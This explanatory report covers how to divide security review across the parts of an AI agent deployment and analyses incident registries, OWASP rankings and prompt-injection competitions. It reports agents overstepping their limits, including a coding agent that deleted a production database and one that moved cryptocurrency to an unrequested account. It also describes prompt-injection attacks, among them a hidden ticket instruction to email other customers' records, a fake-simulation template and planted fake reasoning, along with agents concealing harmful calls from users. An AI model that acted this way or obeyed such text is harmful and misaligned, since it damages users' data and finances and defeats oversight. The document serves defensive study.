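# Dividing Security Review and Testing Across the Parts of an AI Agent Deployment

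## The parts of an agent deployment and who can review them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps. If a parcel is late, an agent can look up the order, refund it and email the customer, while a chatbot can only write about the problem. According to the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, an agent consists of at least one generative model and the software that gives it tools.

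The deployer is the organisation that runs an agent on its own systems and data. It is usually separate from the developer, which trained the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the deployer's job as selecting the model and tools, setting policy and provisioning credentials. The deployer can rarely retrain the model. Security review of an agent therefore covers parts that several organisations control, and some of those parts are much easier to check than others.

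### One refund request, step by step

A hypothetical online retailer has a support agent that reads tickets, queries a customer database, issues refunds and sends email. A customer, Dana, writes that her $48 kettle never arrived and asks for a refund.

The retailer's own program, which engineers call the harness, starts the work by sending the model a list of available tools, the text of Dana's ticket and the system prompt, which holds the retailer's standing instructions (refund lost parcels, never discuss other customers). The ticket is retrieved content, meaning text written by someone else that the agent reads while it works. The instructions and the ticket reach the model together as language, and nothing in the format forces the model to treat the instructions as commands and the ticket as information.

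The model answers with a function call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as `find_orders(customer="dana@example.com")`. Nothing happens in the database until other software executes the request. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

That software is the tool, a function outside the model. `find_orders` logs in to the customer database, which is the data store, with a credential, a key that the database accepts as proof of identity. The credential carries the agent's permissions, which are what the agent can read, change or send, regardless of its instructions. If the credential gives access to every customer's record, the agent can read them all. The line in the system prompt about other customers changes only what the model tends to request.

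The harness returns Dana's order to the model, which then emits `issue_refund(order=4471, amount=48)`. *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, advises against making the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. If the code has already identified Dana's order, the retailer can offer a refund function with no order-number parameter and let the code supply the number. Then no wording in a ticket can make the model refund somebody else's order, provided the code identified the right one.

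The refund function passes the request to an outside payment vendor. Refunds above $200 wait at the human approval step until a supervisor clicks to approve them. Dana's refund is smaller, so it goes through without approval, and a final function call sends her an email.

Who can read a tool's code depends on where it runs. According to Anthropic, most tools run the deployer's own code, but a few, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, where the deployer sees the request and the result but not the code. Many other tools come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. A retailer that installs one of these tools from source can read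 its code, but usually can't if a vendor hosts the server.

| Part | Who controls it | Review it admits | What the review yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer; the deployer picks the model | Repeated sampling; developer's documents | Estimated rate |
| System prompt | Deployer | Reading, then sampling | Yes or no on the wording, a rate for its effect |
| Retrieved content | Whoever wrote it; the deployer picks the sources | Configuration check of the sources; sampling with hostile text | Yes or no on the sources, a rate for the model's reaction |
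| Function call | Deployer defines the form, the model fills it in | Reading the definition; sampling the values | Yes or no on the form, a rate for the values |
| Tool code | Deployer or tool vendor | Reading code, where the deployer has it | Yes or no on a specific question |
| Credential | Deployer | Configuration check | Yes or no |
| Data store | Deployer, sometimes with a hosting vendor | Configuration check; inventory of contents | Yes or no |
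| Outside vendor | The vendor; the deployer picks it and signs the contract | Documents from the supplier | Second-hand evidence with a date on it |
| Human approval | Deployer | Configuration check; sampling of decisions | Yes or no on whether the step exists, a rate for how often it catches errors |

### Verifying a configuration and sampling behaviour

Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the agent's credential can delete stored data. Cloud providers sell tools that check this. The reviewer supplies a permission policy and a list of actions it must not allow, and the tool returns PASS or FAIL. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives the example of deleting a storage bucket. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*, a pass gives a high degree of assurance that the policy does not grant the access. A person can inspect a failed check by hand.

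A PASS holds for every ticket, whatever it contains, until somebody edits the policy. The retailer needs to run the check only once per configuration and can rerun it automatically at every change. But a PASS on deletion doesn't settle whether the agent should see card numbers, and it doesn't cover a second key that someone left in a file the agent can read. Reading tool code has a similar limit. A reviewer can establish that the refund function rejects amounts above the order's price without establishing that the function has no flaws.

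Nobody can run such a check on the model. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of which simulates customer service with refunds and changed bookings. They set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to zero. Outcomes still varied between runs, and the researchers point to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on shared servers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change this setting.

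Rabanser and colleagues score a task's consistency by taking the share of successful runs, $\hat{p}$, and computing $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because both results are repeatable. A task that succeeds in three of five scores 0.04. They found low outcome consistency across all the models, so one successful demonstration of Dana's refund is weak evidence that the next one will succeed. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), first-attempt success rates in published evaluations are too often calculated from a single run.

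More runs let a tester rule out lower error rates. If the model acts wrongly on a share $p$ of requests, the chance of seeing no error in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, the upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence. After 300 runs without an error, the bound is about one request in a hundred. Lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without an error.

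Even those figures are optimistic, because they assume independent runs on inputs that resemble real traffic. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates variation between tasks from variation between repeated attempts at the same task. Running Dana's ticket three hundred times gives a good measure of how the agent handles that ticket, but little information about how it will handle the next customer's. An attacker also searches for a ticket that works rather than picking one at random. And when the developer ships a new model version or the retailer rewrites the prompt, the old sample no longer describes the deployed system.

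The work needed to verify a permission depends on how many configurations the deployer has, while the work needed for sampling depends on how rare a failure the deployer wants to rule out. The deployer also has to repeat the sampling with every update.

A deployer can sometimes move a rule out of the prompt, where it has to be tested by sampling, and into code that a reviewer can check by reading. If "Never refund more than the customer paid" is in the system prompt, the model may not follow it, and the retailer has to sample the model's behaviour to learn how often it does. Three lines in the refund function can enforce the same rule, and a reviewer can check them directly. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend this division for database access, where the model may propose a query but a separate policy engine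 decides whether it runs. They prefer such fixed controls wherever someone can state the rule outside the model, because controls in the prompt "remain statistical". In practice, developers often don't do this. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes developers who leave security to the model through ambiguous prompts, or to end users who can't fully judge the risk.

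Human approval is only partly a fixed control. A reviewer can confirm that refunds above $200 wait for a supervisor, but that doesn't show whether the supervisor reads the request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that approvals people passively click through may create an illusion of oversight.

The retailer can neither read the payment company's code nor check its settings, so it relies on vendor assurance, which consists of audit reports, certificates, questionnaires and contract terms. These can establish whether an audit took place, but they are weaker evidence of whether the vendor is secure today. The model developer also supplies documents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes model and system cards, in which developers describe a model and the tests they ran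 on it, as upstream evidence. These cards can't fully cover the risks of a deployed agent because, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), some risks arise only once a model is inside a particular agent with particular tools, and the model's provider cannot fully anticipate them.

### Failures with and without an attacker

Now suppose a different ticket contains an ordinary complaint followed by a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to look up another customer's orders and send them to a specified address before replying. If the model follows the instruction, it calls `find_orders` and then `send_email`. Both calls are well formed, the credential is valid, and the tool code works as intended.

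This is prompt injection, text that makes a model depart from its instructions. Here it is indirect, because it arrives in content that the agent reads. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the agent as a user. Security engineers recognise this as an old problem called the confused deputy. The author of the ticket has no right to see another customer's orders, but the agent does, so the author uses the ticket to exploit the agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat injection as a way to bypass authorisation as well as a weakness of models. They also point out that an email inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a channel through which strangers can send it instructions. The same is true of the retailer's ticket queue.

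Testers look for this weakness through prompt-level red-teaming, in which they feed the agent adversarial text and observe what it does. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wanted.

Dana's request can go wrong without an attacker. The model might find two orders under her name and refund both, or write 480 instead of 48. A no-attacker failure is harm that an agent does without any adversarial input. NIST puts these failures in a separate class from adversarial attacks and deliberately planted backdoors, noting that models nobody has compromised may still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. In the customer-service benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common way agents broke the rules.

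Red-teaming with hostile tickets will mostly miss the doubled refund, because an honest ticket triggers it. A limit in the refund function works for both kinds of ticket, since it applies regardless of what led the model to call the function.

### Likelihood and reachable harm

The expected harm from a request is at most $p \times H$, where $p$ is the likelihood that the model acts wrongly on that request and $H$ is the reachable harm, meaning the worst outcome that the agent's permissions allow if it does. A better model or prompt lowers $p$, and narrower permissions lower $H$.

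Rabanser and colleagues calculate a similar product for their safety score, multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. They keep that score out of their overall reliability figure because an average would overstate the reliability of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. But they measure severity from violations observed in test runs, while the retailer can work out reachable harm without test runs, using the credentials and the tool code, before the first ticket arrives.

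If the credential gives access to the whole customer table and the email tool accepts any address, the hidden sentence could at worst cause the agent to email the whole table to a stranger. If the database instead returns only the records of the customer who opened the ticket, and the email tool sends only to the address on file, the sentence may fool the model just as often, but the attacker receives only a copy of his own orders. Natanzi and Tang illustrate the general point with text that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

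Reachable harm doesn't fall to zero, however, because a support agent needs to be able to issue some refunds. A limit on each refund also doesn't cap the total. A thousand wrong refunds of $48 come to $48,000, even though each is within the limit. Surapani and colleagues list bounds on such accumulated actions among the main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation. Within the range of actions the agent needs for its work, how much goes wrong still depends on how likely the agent is to make errors, which only sampling can estimate.

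So the retailer has reasons to spend time on every row of the table, but not enough time for all of them. It could run another few hundred test tickets, read the refund code, ask the payment company for its latest audit report, or go through the database policy line by line. It has to decide where the next day of review would do the most good.

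## What 487 public incident records show about where agents fail

The retailer wants to know which parts of an agent cause trouble in practice so it can decide where to spend its next day of review. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of agent-related events, disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026, and labels them all in the same way. The records are good evidence that certain kinds of failure happen, but much weaker evidence of how often they happen. The retailer can't use them to determine which part of its own agent is the most dangerous.

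### How the registry counts an event

Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidate records across 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' own write-ups, press reports and court records. Many described the same event, so a curator checked every suspected match by hand and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record had to include a source the team could retrieve and a verbatim quotation from it. The quotation confirms that someone made the claim but doesn't establish that the claim is true.

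One label on each record identifies who acted. In 380 records, the agent itself took the consequential step. In 69, the AI system was the target, and in 36, a person acted on something a model had written. The other two contain only a response that someone elicited from a model. The boundaries between these categories are blurry, and the team marked 113 records as debatable. Depending on how those are settled, the share of agent-acted records with real harm ranges from 27% to 42%.

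A second label indicates how the event became public. "In the wild" means somebody observed an actual or attempted attack. A "safety failure" is a no-attacker failure, meaning no adversary triggered it. In a responsible disclosure, the finder reports a weakness in a product so that the vendor can fix it. In a research demonstration, researchers carry out an attack to show that it works.

The third label, realised harm, applies only if a real party suffered a consequence. One example is a coding agent on the Replit platform that reportedly deleted a production database in July 2025. In EchoLeak, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. That incident counts as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer.

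### Harm with and without an attacker

The table gives counts for the whole registry and for the generative AI systems that took the action themselves, which most closely match the retailer's support agent. The figures for this smaller group are sums from Kumar and colleagues' published breakdown by level of autonomy.

| How the event surfaced | All records | Realised harm | Generative systems that acted | Realised harm |
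|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| No-attacker failure | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Of the 184 records with realised harm, 179 are attacks in the wild or failures with no attacker. The other five are disclosures and demonstrations, which make up more than half of the registry. One of the five is a research demonstration that ran code on the machines of 16 users who hadn't consented. The overall share of records with harm, 38%, therefore depends mostly on how many vulnerability reports the team collected. If researchers had published twice as many, at the same rate of harm, the share would be about 24%, even though agents would be no safer.

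The number of failures with no attacker drops from 92 to 38 in the smaller group. Of the 54 excluded records, 10 are cases in which something other than the agent took the harmful step, and 44 concern physical machines, such as vehicles, that run on other kinds of AI. A deployer of software agents who quotes "87 of 92" is therefore using a figure in which about half the records concern such machines.

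Even so, 34 of the 81 harms in the smaller group (42%) happened without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues list mechanisms for failures without an attacker that include destructive shell commands (commands typed directly to the operating system) and publishing things nobody told the agent to publish.

Knowing which part failed in each incident would be more useful. Kumar and colleagues label each record with one or more of twelve attack surfaces, but they don't give a count for any of them. They also sort triggers into eight families, such as indirect prompt injection, malicious components and conventional vulnerabilities, but they give a count only for "other", which has 113 records. A deployer could make the missing counts using exports from Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the website that hosts the records.

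I would be easy to expect too much from such a count, though.

Most of the twelve surfaces are types of product, such as coding agents, browser agents and consumer chatbots. Only a few, such as MCP servers, plug-ins and memory stores, are parts that somebody could review separately, and credentials aren't among them.

### What attack tests leave out

Kumar and colleagues intend the registry for a different purpose, which is to check what a set of tests omits. They try this on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for indirect prompt injection. InjecAgent combines 17 tools that an agent might use on a user's behalf with 62 attacks, which gives 1,054 cases. In every case, the tool's response contains an instruction from the attacker, like the hidden sentence in the retailer's ticket.

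The comparison matches each of InjecAgent's 17 tools to the surface it most resembles. This assigns 434 test cases each to enterprise assistants and browser agents, and 186 to coding agents. The other nine surfaces, including MCP servers, memory stores and multi-agent systems, get none. The count of 3 surfaces out of 12 depends on these judgements of resemblance. InjecAgent runs every case in one generic test program, so a literal count would be one surface.

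The second gap doesn't depend on the matching. All 1,054 cases contain an attack, so InjecAgent can't catch an agent that refunds two orders because it found two under the same name. Kumar and colleagues say that to catch this, a tester has to vary the workload, system state, permissions or error recovery, without any attacker's text. The retailer could create a customer with two identical kettle orders, or make the payment service time out just after paying, and see whether the agent pays twice.

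InjecAgent is a single benchmark designed to measure injection, so it is little evidence of how agents are tested in general. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) took a wider view in their literature review, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. They screened 743 publications, kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025, and sorted those by the layer of the agent where the main vulnerability lies. The perception layer, which covers prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and similar manipulation of inputs, accounts for 66% of the papers (about 56). The action layer, which covers tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes, accounts for 4.7% (four papers).

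Hossain and colleagues call this distribution misaligned with real-world risk, but their count of papers doesn't measure how deployed agents fail. Their sorting may also exaggerate the contrast. An attack that begins with a hostile email and ends with a harmful function call involves both layers, but they assigned each paper only one primary vulnerability. The review is a preprint, and one person coded most of the papers, although a second reviewer who independently coded 15 of them agreed on the vulnerability type 94% of the time.

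Even so, a deployer who builds a test plan from the published attacks will have many hostile prompts and very few tests of tools.

### Why the counts cannot rank components

Suppose the retailer did count the records by surface and found 40 for coding agents and 10 for support agents. It might conclude that coding agents are four times as risky. The number of records $R$ for any type of agent is roughly

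$$R = N \times f \times d$$

where $N$ is the number of agents in use, $f$ is the share that fail, and $d$ is the share of failures that become public and reach the registry. The retailer wants to know $f$, and the registry supplies only $R$.

If companies ran two million coding agents and 50,000 support agents, and the same share of failures became public for both, the recorded failures would come to 20 per million coding agents and 200 per million support agents, and the ranking would reverse. These deployment figures are invented because nobody has published the real ones. Kumar and colleagues state that no count in their paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk or how well a control works.

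The share $d$ also varies, because it depends on who chooses to publish. One security research blog, Embrace The Red, supplies 75 of the 336 records on generative systems that acted, and none of the 75 involves realised harm. Without that blog, the share of records with harm in this group rises from 24% to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%, but also removes half of the records. Vendors that run good disclosure programmes also look worse than vendors that don't disclose, and controls that work are seldom reported.

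These records don't show that autonomy makes agents far more dangerous, though it may. Harm appears in 8% of the records on assistants and 54% of those on fully autonomous agents, but the two groups contain different mixes of record types. Disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants and 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave every autonomy level in the full registry the same mix of record types, the shares with harm were 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. The group that needs approval contains only three records of attacks in the wild or no-attacker failures, too few to support the adjustment.

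Even with reliable counts of deployments, the retailer couldn't tell which part to review without knowing what the agent had permission to do and whether any safeguard held. Tool access is listed as "unknown" in all 487 records, and in 390 of them the source doesn't describe how the controls performed. Many failures also involve several parts. The team tagged its records with categories from a list of agentic risks by OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, and 350 of the 451 records within that list's scope carry more than one category. Determining whether a narrower credential would have stopped a given failure requires reading that case.

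Kumar and colleagues also have a conflict of interest. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, and they use the registry to generate scenarios for their own red-teaming method, so they stand to benefit from finding a gap in existing tests. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the first person's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. The claims that require the least trust are those anyone can verify, such as the absence of attack-free cases in InjecAgent.

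### Cyera's count of failures without an attacker

Cyera, a data-security vendor, has published a larger count of failures that involved no attacker. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started from 7,246 public reports dated September 2023 to May 2026. They used a Claude model to clean and cluster the reports, reviewed the results manually, and verified 344 incidents as relevant to businesses. They found that in 188 of these (55%), an AI system did the damage with no attacker involved.

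The largest group in Halamish and Tokarev's count is 65 cases of destroyed data or code, including the production database at the software company PocketOS. They say that in almost all of these cases, a coding agent could run commands or change a repository without a confirmation step. Their other cases include a user's report that Claude Code, asked to close one cryptocurrency position, moved about 1,446 USDT (a currency pegged to the dollar) into a different account. The agent had the authority to make the transfer without anyone's approval.

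The three main categories add up to 218 incidents, 30 more than the 188 they are supposed to divide, and Halamish and Tokarev don't explain whether some incidents appear twice. They also report 65 deletions in their text but 69 in their chart. Some of the examples don't fit the heading, either. Halamish and Tokarev attribute the exposure of customer records at Sears Home Services to a publicly accessible database or interface, a storage mistake that would have exposed the records whatever the chatbot did. Kumar and colleagues use a separate label for events in which the AI system was the target.

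Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump starting in December. They attribute the rise to agents receiving more permissions. That could well have contributed, but so could a larger number of agents or more people choosing to report incidents such as a deleted folder. In the formula above, $N$, $f$ and $d$ may all have risen, and the curve doesn't show how much each contributed.

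They also claim that five controls, beginning with approval for irreversible actions, would have prevented most of the 344 incidents. They don't show a case-by-case check, and Cyera has an interest in the answer. Requiring approval before a deletion is sensible and would plausibly have stopped many of the 65, but the evidence for that comes from how the individual incidents happened, and the total adds little to it.

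Cyera's count doesn't independently confirm the registry's, because both teams drew on public incident databases and the same dramatic deletions probably appear in both. The two collections do show that agents have caused real losses many times without any hostile input. Deployers' tests should therefore include honest requests, even if the failure rate is unknown.

### OWASP's ranking and the missing prompt injections

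OWASP also publishes a top ten list of risks for applications built on language models. Earlier editions were based on a vote among practitioners. For the August 2026 edition, the project checked the vote against incidents for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, a security company that interviewed the project's co-founder Steve Wilson, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database and built classifiers to sort them, but only 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

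The incidents count for 25% of the ranking and the vote for 75%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leaders chose this split because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement. The choice is defensible because OWASP's incidents lack a denominator, just as the registry's do. It also makes the list mainly a record of expert opinion. Many practitioners know about failures that never become public, but they also tend to notice the risks they work on, and OWASP (2026) names several security vendors among the project's sponsors.

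Misinformation had the largest gap between its rank in the vote and its rank in the incident records. In OWASP's usage, the category includes a wrong answer that an agent then acts on. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the records, so it rose from ninth place to seventh. An agent that misreads a refund of 48 as 480 and issues it would fit this category, even with no attacker involved.

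Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires, rose from sixth to third, with support from both the vote and the incidents. This agreement is some reason to review permissions early. But hindsight weakens this evidence, because an agent can only do damage through something it was able to do, so almost any damaging action can look like excessive agency afterward. The list is also limited to models that serve as components of an application. OWASP covers models that act through tools in a separate agentic list, so the retailer's agent falls partly outside this one.

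Prompt injection ranks first for the third year running, but it wouldn't make the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". It calls this a defence effect, meaning that prevention lowers the incident count and so makes the risk look smaller than it is.

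This could be right. Few people die of a disease when everyone is vaccinated against it, and that doesn't make the vaccine a waste. But one could give the same reply to explain away a low count for any risk that experts worry about, so it needs support beyond the low count itself.

The number of recorded injection incidents is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the share of successes that somebody notices, publishes and labels "prompt injection". OWASP's explanation is about the share that succeed, but the count could also be low because there were few attempts or because few successes were recorded as prompt injection.

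There may be few attempts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies which found that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and compromised software suppliers, to sophisticated attacks on a model. Those studies date from 2023 and 2024, before agents were common in business, and hiding a sentence in an email isn't expensive either. This explanation may therefore be getting weaker, but it doesn't depend on attacks being prevented.

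Prompt injection may also rank low because of how incidents are classified. If a hidden sentence makes the retailer's agent email customer records to a stranger, a classifier could reasonably file the event under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency, and the injection that caused it would not be counted. OWASP published a report on agentic security in June 2026, two months before the new list. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes that report as finding that prompt injection is the common factor in most of the incidents, and notes that OWASP maps it to six of the ten categories in its agentic list. This is hard to reconcile with prompt injection missing the top ten when risks are ranked by incidents, although the two documents use different collections, which may explain part of the gap.

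Some successful attacks may also go unrecognised. An investigator who has only the email an agent sent can't tell whether an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake caused it. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include the agent's messages, tool use and memory accesses. They note that EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't specify which fields to record for tool calls. They also note that a slow compromise may be discovered only after the logs are gone.

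Sensitive information disclosure offers a rough test of the defence effect. Organisations have spent heavily on preventing data leaks for decades, so prevention should push that count down as well. Yet Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that it ranks second in both the vote and the incident data, the only entry whose two ranks match. OWASP could answer that defences against leaks work less well than defences against injection. That would be surprising, because the project's leaders tell readers to assume that the model will be fooled. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them, and *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel calls the problem unresolved.

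Injections may often fool the model but achieve nothing, because the agent can't reach anything worth stealing or a person has to approve the next step. Public databases would rarely record such events. If this is why the count is low, permissions and approvals are preventing more harm than prompt filters, and the retailer should spend more of its time on them. But we can't tell from OWASP's incident data whether this is the reason, or whether there were few attempts or incidents were filed oddly, because the data doesn't include failed attempts.

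My reading would be that the low count says little in either direction.

Prompt injection ranks first in the judgement of practitioners, who may well be right. Testing the defence effect would require counting attempts as well as successes, and comparing well-defended agents with poorly defended ones. The retailer can do a small part of this by logging how many tickets contain hidden instructions, how many of those lead to a function call, and how many of those calls the database or email tool rejects.

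## Choosing the model: the public prompt-injection competitions

The retailer can't retrain its model, but it can buy a different one. The best public evidence on how much that would help comes from competitions in which people attack many models in the same scenarios for prize money.

### Thirteen models and 272,000 attempts

Gray Swan, a security firm that AI developers hire to attack their models, ran one of these competitions in late 2025. Its partners included the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

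Each of the 41 scenarios starts partway through a legitimate task. The attacker writes text for one fixed place in something the agent reads, such as an email or a product review, and the agent then takes its next turn. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the body of a marketing message. The attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Eighteen scenarios involve agents that call tools, as the retailer's does, 15 involve coding agents, and eight involve agents that operate a computer through screenshots.

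In most scenarios, an attempt had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful function call, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply hid this from the user. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that passed) ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

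The concealment check makes these rates too low for the retailer's purposes. If a hidden sentence in a ticket makes the agent email customer records to a stranger, the harm is the same whether or not the agent mentions it afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the harmful call in about 16% of attempts, and robust models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 made it in 1% to 3%.

The ranking of models is more reliable than the attack success rates. Participants saw random names instead of the models' real ones, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the attack success rate against a model and the number of people who attacked it. The rates are harder to apply to a real attack, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which function call to aim for, and a stranger writing to the retailer would usually have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their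 rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That seems too strong, because the rates average over beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker with the same information would succeed more often than the average.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two more. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. For most models, the success rate was far higher than in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked at least once.

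Whether an attack worked on other models depended on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry. An attacker who practises on a weak, freely available model therefore gains little against the strongest ones. But if the retailer sends simple tickets to a cheaper model, it has to judge its exposure by that model.

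Some attacks also carried over between scenarios. In one template, the attacker tells the agent that it is inside a simulation and presents a fake control panel. With small wording changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. So even a small retailer that no expert would study can face an expert's attack adapted to its details.

### Size, capability and reasoning

Two studies from 2025 tested whether a buyer like the retailer can choose a model by its size or capability instead of its security results, and their results partly conflict.

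The first came out of an earlier Gray Swan competition, in which almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in March and April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, built a benchmark from the best attacks and ran it on 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 queries. The researchers found only a limited link between robustness and a model's size, capability or reasoning time. GPT-4.5, for example, is much larger than GPT-4o and does better on capability tests, but it wasn't correspondingly more robust. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

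The second study is the b3 benchmark, which the security company Lakera built with UK AISI. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, don't run whole agents. They freeze ten applications at the moment when the model is about to respond to hostile text, and give each application three levels of defence, which makes 30 test situations. Players of an online game wrote 194,331 attacks for these situations, and the researchers kept the 210 strongest. Each situation gets the 21 attacks that belong to its application, five times each. A score $s$ between 0 and 1 records how fully a response met the attacker's goal, and the model's vulnerability is the average:

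$$V = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{\text{situations}}\ \frac{1}{21}\sum_{\text{attacks}}\ \frac{1}{5}\sum_{\text{runs}} s$$

Bazinska and colleagues compared 34 models and found that size made no meaningful difference to security. Turning reasoning on made most models more secure, except for very small ones. More capable models also tended to be more secure, although the two most capable ranked 8th and 14th for security.

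Bazinska and colleagues' finding on reasoning conflicts less with the earlier study than they suggest, because Zou and colleagues call their own evidence on reasoning inconclusive, and it comes from only a few models. The b3 comparison is better controlled because it runs the same model with reasoning on and off. Dziemian and colleagues saw the same effect in Kimi K2, the one model they tested both ways. With reasoning, 30% of the rerun attacks succeeded, compared with 35% without.

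Reasoning probably helps against known attacks, but it is still unclear how much it helps against attacks written with reasoning in mind. Players wrote the b3 attacks against seven models, mostly older than those at the top of the b3 ranking, and the attacks stay fixed. In Gray Swan's later competition, the most successful strategy was to plant fake reasoning in the text that the model reads. Most of the models in that competition had reasoning switched off, so nobody knows how well this strategy works when reasoning is on.

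The evidence on capability is also weaker than it looks. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on a test of graduate-level science questions. With 13 models, a correlation needs a magnitude of about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so this one falls short, but the study could easily have missed a moderate link. The exceptions to the trend are more useful to a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the science questions, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A retailer that chose on capability alone could have ended up with Gemini, the least robust model in the competition.

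Claude models ranked highest in both b3 and the later competition. Anthropic proposed that competition and commented on its design, so it helps to have a second ranking from a different company. Sonnet 4.5 beat the smaller Haiku 4.5 in the competition, but b3 reversed that order, so small differences between good models may come from the test.

### What developers report about newer models

All of these models have successors. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan repeated its competition several times in 2026. Developers also publish injection results in the system cards of new models. Anthropic uses a benchmark that it developed with Gray Swan, UK AISI and CAISI. According to the Japanese news site TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks.

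The figures below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Anthropic reported all of them itself, including those for competitors' models.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
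| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | – | 16.5% |
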